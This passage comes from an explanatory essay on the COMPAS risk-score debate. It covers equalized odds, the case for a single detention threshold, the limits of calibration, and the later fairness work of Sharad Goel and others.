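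Their method keeps the original score and changes the cutoffs. For each group, they plot a curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. If the two groups' curves cross at a useful point, a separate cutoff for each group gives both the same error rates. Otherwise, they pick a point that both groups can reach and make predictions for the better-predicted group less accurate to match it, using two cutoffs for that group. People below both are labelled low risk, people above both are labelled higher risk, and a weighted coin toss decides for anyone in between.

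Predictions for everyone are therefore only as accurate as those for the group that is hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it gives decision-makers a reason to collect better data on that group. Goel and his co-authors rejected this kind of adjustment as unequal treatment.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit of their own test that applies equally to ProPublica's and Northpointe's. They constructed two lending scenarios. In one, the score uses a feature such as the language spoken at home, which reveals a person's group but has no other bearing on repayment. In the other, it uses income, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Only the first looks like profiling, yet the scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both, so no statistic calculated from those three, including error rates, predictive values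 and calibration, can distinguish the scenarios. Even a list of the features would not be enough without some judgement about what each one means and what causes what. Publishing Northpointe's formula, which Goel and his co-authors wanted for a full assessment of COMPAS, would therefore have provided only part of what that assessment required.

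## Which standard did Goel defend, and where was the dispute left?

In December 2016, after the proofs had appeared, ProPublica published another article about COMPAS. The reporters quoted the Post article's claim that no risk score can satisfy both standards of fairness, and concluded that the racial bias in COMPAS "arises inevitably from the test's design". Goel and his co-authors had not drawn that conclusion.

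### One theorem, two conclusions

The theorem shows that a tool cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but judging whether COMPAS is biased also takes a premise about which property fairness requires. ProPublica assumed that a fair tool errs equally often in each group, in which case a tool designed for predictive parity has bias built in. Goel and his co-authors assumed that a fair court treats equally risky people equally, in which case Broward's unequal error rates are not a sign of bias. Both arguments are valid, but their premises are not mathematical claims.

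Nathan Srebro, who had proposed equalized odds with Hardt and Price, told ProPublica that predictive parity amounts to "optimal discrimination", because one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Chouldechova spoke more openly about the drawback of the alternative, saying that to create equal outcomes, "You would have to treat people differently." Goel and his co-authors objected to this different treatment.

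According to ProPublica, the research suggested that courts could wrongly label fewer black defendants without losing the ability to predict crime. ProPublica's example was Chouldechova's reworked cut-offs, which equalised the error rates. The claim is right in that the total number of mistakes would hardly change. On ProPublica's counts, giving black defendants the same error rates as white defendants would mean about 380 fewer non-reoffenders labelled higher risk and about 375 more reoffenders labelled low risk. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly, compared with releasing someone who is then arrested again.

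Northpointe had no comment on the research. Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores after ProPublica's first article or the papers that followed.

### The case for a single threshold

Goel, Corbett-Davies and their colleagues made their fuller case in the 2017 paper with Huq. They asked which rule a court should follow if it wants to prevent violent crime but also regards detention as harmful.

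Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let *c* be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If *c* is 0.2, five detentions are as bad as one violent crime. Detaining someone prevents *p* crimes on average and costs *c*, so the value of a rule is:

utility = the sum of (*p* − *c*) over everyone detained

Each person with *p* above *c* adds to this sum and each person below *c* subtracts from it, so the best rule detains everyone above *c* and nobody below it. The calculation does not include race, so the threshold is the same for everyone.

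Goel and his co-authors proved that if the court must also have equal false positive rates across races, the best rule uses a risk threshold within each race. Under any other rule, the court detains some low-risk members of a group while releasing some higher-risk members, and it can swap them. Low-risk people are more likely to be harmless, so an even swap frees more harmless people than it jails. The court can then detain additional high-risk people until the group's false positive rate returns to its original level, which prevents more crime than the original rule did. But the thresholds that equalise false positive rates will almost always differ between groups. A court might, for example, detain black defendants with a risk of at least 20 percent and white defendants with a risk of at least 10 percent.

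Under that rule, a white defendant with a 15 percent risk goes to jail and a black defendant with the same risk goes home. The authors thought American courts would probably subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. They counted this in favour of a single threshold.

To estimate the size of the trade-off, they used 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and counted only arrests for violent crime within two years. They did not use the COMPAS scores. They trained their own model without race as an input, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. Each rule detained 30 percent of defendants, which matched the share with a COMPAS violence score of 5 or more. The table compares three fairness rules with a single threshold:

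| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Among all 3,377 defendants, requiring equal false positive rates would jail about 140 people in place of 140 riskier ones. The authors call the people who would be jailed "low risk", meaning only that they fall below the single threshold.

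The single threshold detained 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people with no arrest for a violent crime, it detained 32 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio for the COMPAS labels in ProPublica's original analysis was 1.9. ProPublica's complaint would therefore also have applied to a court that adopted the rule Goel and his co-authors favoured.

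These estimates are rough. They treat every detention as equally harmful, although jailing a child's only carer does more harm than jailing someone without children, and they leave out long-term effects. The sample was also compiled before ProPublica's follow-up error was discovered, and may contain the same error. Goel and his co-authors wrote that it is "ultimately unclear" which policy is best in a given situation. They suggested reducing the harm while keeping a single threshold, by collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with supervision in the community.

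They also found that a single threshold can conflict with equal false positive rates even when base rates are equal, a case that Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem does not cover. This happens because false positive rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on its average. In an invented example, 30 percent of people in each of two groups reoffend. Everybody in the first group has a 30 percent risk, while half of the second have a 10 percent risk and half have a 50 percent risk. A threshold of 40 percent detains nobody in the first group and half of the second, including 36 percent of the second group's members who would not have reoffended.

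### A calibrated score that discriminates

The 2017 paper also gives an example of the discrimination that calibration cannot rule out. In it, 20 percent of black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains everyone with a risk score above 30 percent. An official who wants to release every white defendant uses criminal records to give black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent. He ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated, since each matches the actual reoffending rate of the defendants who receive it, and the threshold is the same for both races, but the court detains only the black defendants who scored 40 percent.

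Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared this to redlining, in which American lenders judged applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored evidence that individual minority applicants could repay. They had no evidence that any maker of risk scores had deliberately done something similar. But it could happen through carelessness, and they noted that their own standard model had predicted better than COMPAS.

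The false positive rates differ here because of discrimination, whereas in the example with two spreads of risk they differ without any.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel preferred to estimate risk as accurately as possible and then treat similarly risky people similarly. Risk scores made this way will usually be calibrated, but Corbett-Davies and Goel called that "largely incidental" to the reasons for using the scores. They also called calibration a weak guarantee, so it is inaccurate to say that Goel defended it as the standard of fairness. They were willing to use protected traits such as sex, as Wisconsin had done to avoid overstating women's risk.

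### Do unequal error rates matter morally?

Long gives this position a philosophical defence and takes it further. Any procedure based on prediction exposes people to the risk of a wrong decision, and he argues that a fair one sets its threshold by giving proper weight to the interests of everyone exposed to that risk. On this view, equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. In one of his examples, the COMPAS scores stay the same but are used to give cash payments to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would then require black defendants to have a higher score than white defendants to receive the money.

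ProPublica's defenders can reasonably answer that their complaint was about harm. A false positive in Broward could mean jail, whereas in Long's example it means free money, which people don't need to be protected from. Still, the example shows that the moral significance of a false positive rate depends on what happens to the people who are wrongly labelled.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives error rates more weight. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that a score with the same meaning for each group helps officials decide what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what they do. She focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She considers a difference between groups in this ratio a reason to suspect unfairness, but not unfair in itself.

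On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants (805 to 532) and 0.8 among white defendants (349 to 461). Its errors were therefore more often too harsh for black defendants and too lenient for white defendants. But if each label had implied exactly the same chance of reoffending for both races, the ratios would have been even further apart, at about 1.7 and 0.6, so this ratio, which is Hellman's measure, cannot show that the score was faulty. It does raise the question, which calibration does not address, of whether officials would have chosen this balance of errors for black defendants if asked directly.

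### Is the score the right thing to judge?

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, lists the 2017 paper among the academic defences of COMPAS, which he says held that the tool was fair because its scores meant the same thing for both races. This describes the paper poorly, because it shows how a score can be calibrated and still discriminate. But his main objection, that both sides were practising what he calls formal fairness, does apply to it. Formal fairness means judging a single decision by whether the procedure treats people alike. If schooling is unequal, a college that holds every applicant to the same academic standard will reproduce the inequality, and no check of its admissions procedure will reveal a problem.

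Green instead proposes a substantive approach, in which reformers would reduce the social inequalities that produce different base rates and the harm that adverse decisions cause. The theorem would remain true, but it would matter less as the base rates converged and the penalties shrank. His second proposal is close to the alternatives to money bail that Goel and his co-authors had recommended in the Post article. The first is more ambitious and much slower, and it offers little guidance to a judge who has to decide about a defendant today.

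Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Many objections would remain. Pretrial detention based on risk jails people for crimes they have not committed, and defendants may have no practical way to challenge a score they cannot understand. Narayanan does not try to resolve these objections. He argues that the debate over racial disparities crowded them out, and that researchers should study the whole bureaucracy in which an algorithm operates.

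Arvind Narayanan still sees some use for error rates. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, he, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt treated them as a meaningful warning sign of discrimination, but said that no fairness measure should be a constraint that a system must satisfy. This position is notable for Hardt because he had helped invent the best-known method for imposing equal error rates. It is also fairly close to Goel's, although Goel puts less trust in error rates as a warning sign.

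### How people judge unequal performance

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, published in March 2026, Tong, Jung and colleagues tested whether people see unequal performance as unfair. They described a hypothetical system for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B", and created 28 combinations by varying how accurate a separate model would be for each race and how much training data each race had. For each combination, participants rated the fairness of three systems on a scale from 1 to 7. One gave both races the higher of the two accuracies, another gave both the average, and the third kept the original gap.

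Participants preferred equal results when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points, the system that kept the gap received the highest average rating. It scored significantly higher than the system that gave both races the average accuracy, but its lead over the system that gave both the higher accuracy was less certain. Participants showed no clear preference if the group with better results also had more training data. They were more willing to accept the gap if that group had less data, presumably because this suggested to them that cancer was harder to detect in the other group.

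This is weak evidence about COMPAS. The participants judged overall accuracy in medicine, not false positives that send people to jail. The researchers kept 85 of the 380 people who started the survey, and most of those 85 were young and had some technical background. Oddly, participants also rated a ten-point gap above a system that served one race better and the other no worse. The researchers suggest that people treated the original figures as a reference point. The study does show how much people's judgment of a gap depends on the explanation for it. In Broward the explanation is disputed, because nobody knows how much of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

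### Goel's later position

Goel's last detailed comments on COMPAS seem to date from November 2018. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) wrote that different error rates "do not imply an algorithm is biased", and added an argument that was not in the Post article. Police could lower the false positive rate for black defendants by arresting more low-risk black people. With ProPublica's numbers, about 1,640 extra arrests of black people who were rated low risk and never arrested again would lower the rate from 45 to 23 percent, the same as for white defendants. Those people would be arrested needlessly, and nobody already in the data would be treated any better.

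The example shows that equal false positive rates can hide an injustice, but not that unequal rates are harmless. Officials can also manipulate calibration, as the 2017 paper demonstrated. The two authors did not claim that COMPAS was free of problems, and they repeated the Post article's warning about biased arrest data.

Goel later broadened the argument from error rates to formal definitions of fairness in general. He was the last of five authors on *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a rewritten version of the 2018 paper. They argue that such definitions typically lead to policies that are worse on every goal than some available alternative. A college that followed several of the popular definitions could end up with a class both less diverse and less well prepared. They also cite a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial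 risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, a requirement that never became law.

Goel and another set of co-authors, including Chohlas-Wood and Coots, developed an alternative in *Learning to Be Fair* (*Management Science*, 2024). Their example is a programme that gives people free rides to court, where a missed hearing can lead to jail. Spending the money to get as many people to court as possible favours those who live nearby. In Santa Clara County, California, this policy would spend $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client from a budget of $50,000. Equal spending would get fewer people to court. Goel and his co-authors propose asking the people affected, and the officials responsible, how they would balance the two goals, and then calculating the policy that best fits the answer. In their survey of 297 Americans, most were willing to accept some additional missed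 hearings to spend more on Black clients, who lived further away in the survey's scenario.

This partly revises the 2016 view. Goel still rejects equal error rates as a rule, and the rides paper includes an example in which they produce a worse balance than policymakers want. But the status of equal treatment has changed. The Post article called it a fundamental tenet, and the 2017 formula for utility gave no weight to differences between groups. The formula in the rides paper can subtract a penalty for such differences, and the best policy may then use a different cutoff for each group. The change was gradual, since the 2017 paper had already allowed exceptions such as university admissions. None of these papers recommends race-specific thresholds for jailing people, which would face legal obstacles that offering rides to court might not.

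In a talk for alumni of Harvard Kennedy School, Goel called the choice between increasing court appearances and distributing rides more equally "a normative problem". He said an algorithm can carry out whatever balance people choose but cannot determine which balance they should choose. He did not discuss COMPAS, but he described a case in which he considered unequal burdens discriminatory even without a racial motive. Police in Nashville were stopping drivers for faults such as broken tail lights, and they stopped black drivers about 70 percent more often than white drivers. The police hoped the stops would reduce serious crime, but Goel and his colleagues found no such effect. The department then cut its traffic stops by about 60 percent within a year, and serious crime did not rise.

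Applying the same test to Broward County would mean finding out whether detaining people with high scores prevented enough crime to justify jailing so many black defendants who would not have reoffended. That cannot be worked out from ProPublica's file of scores and later arrests, because the file does not show what would have happened if the judges had decided differently.
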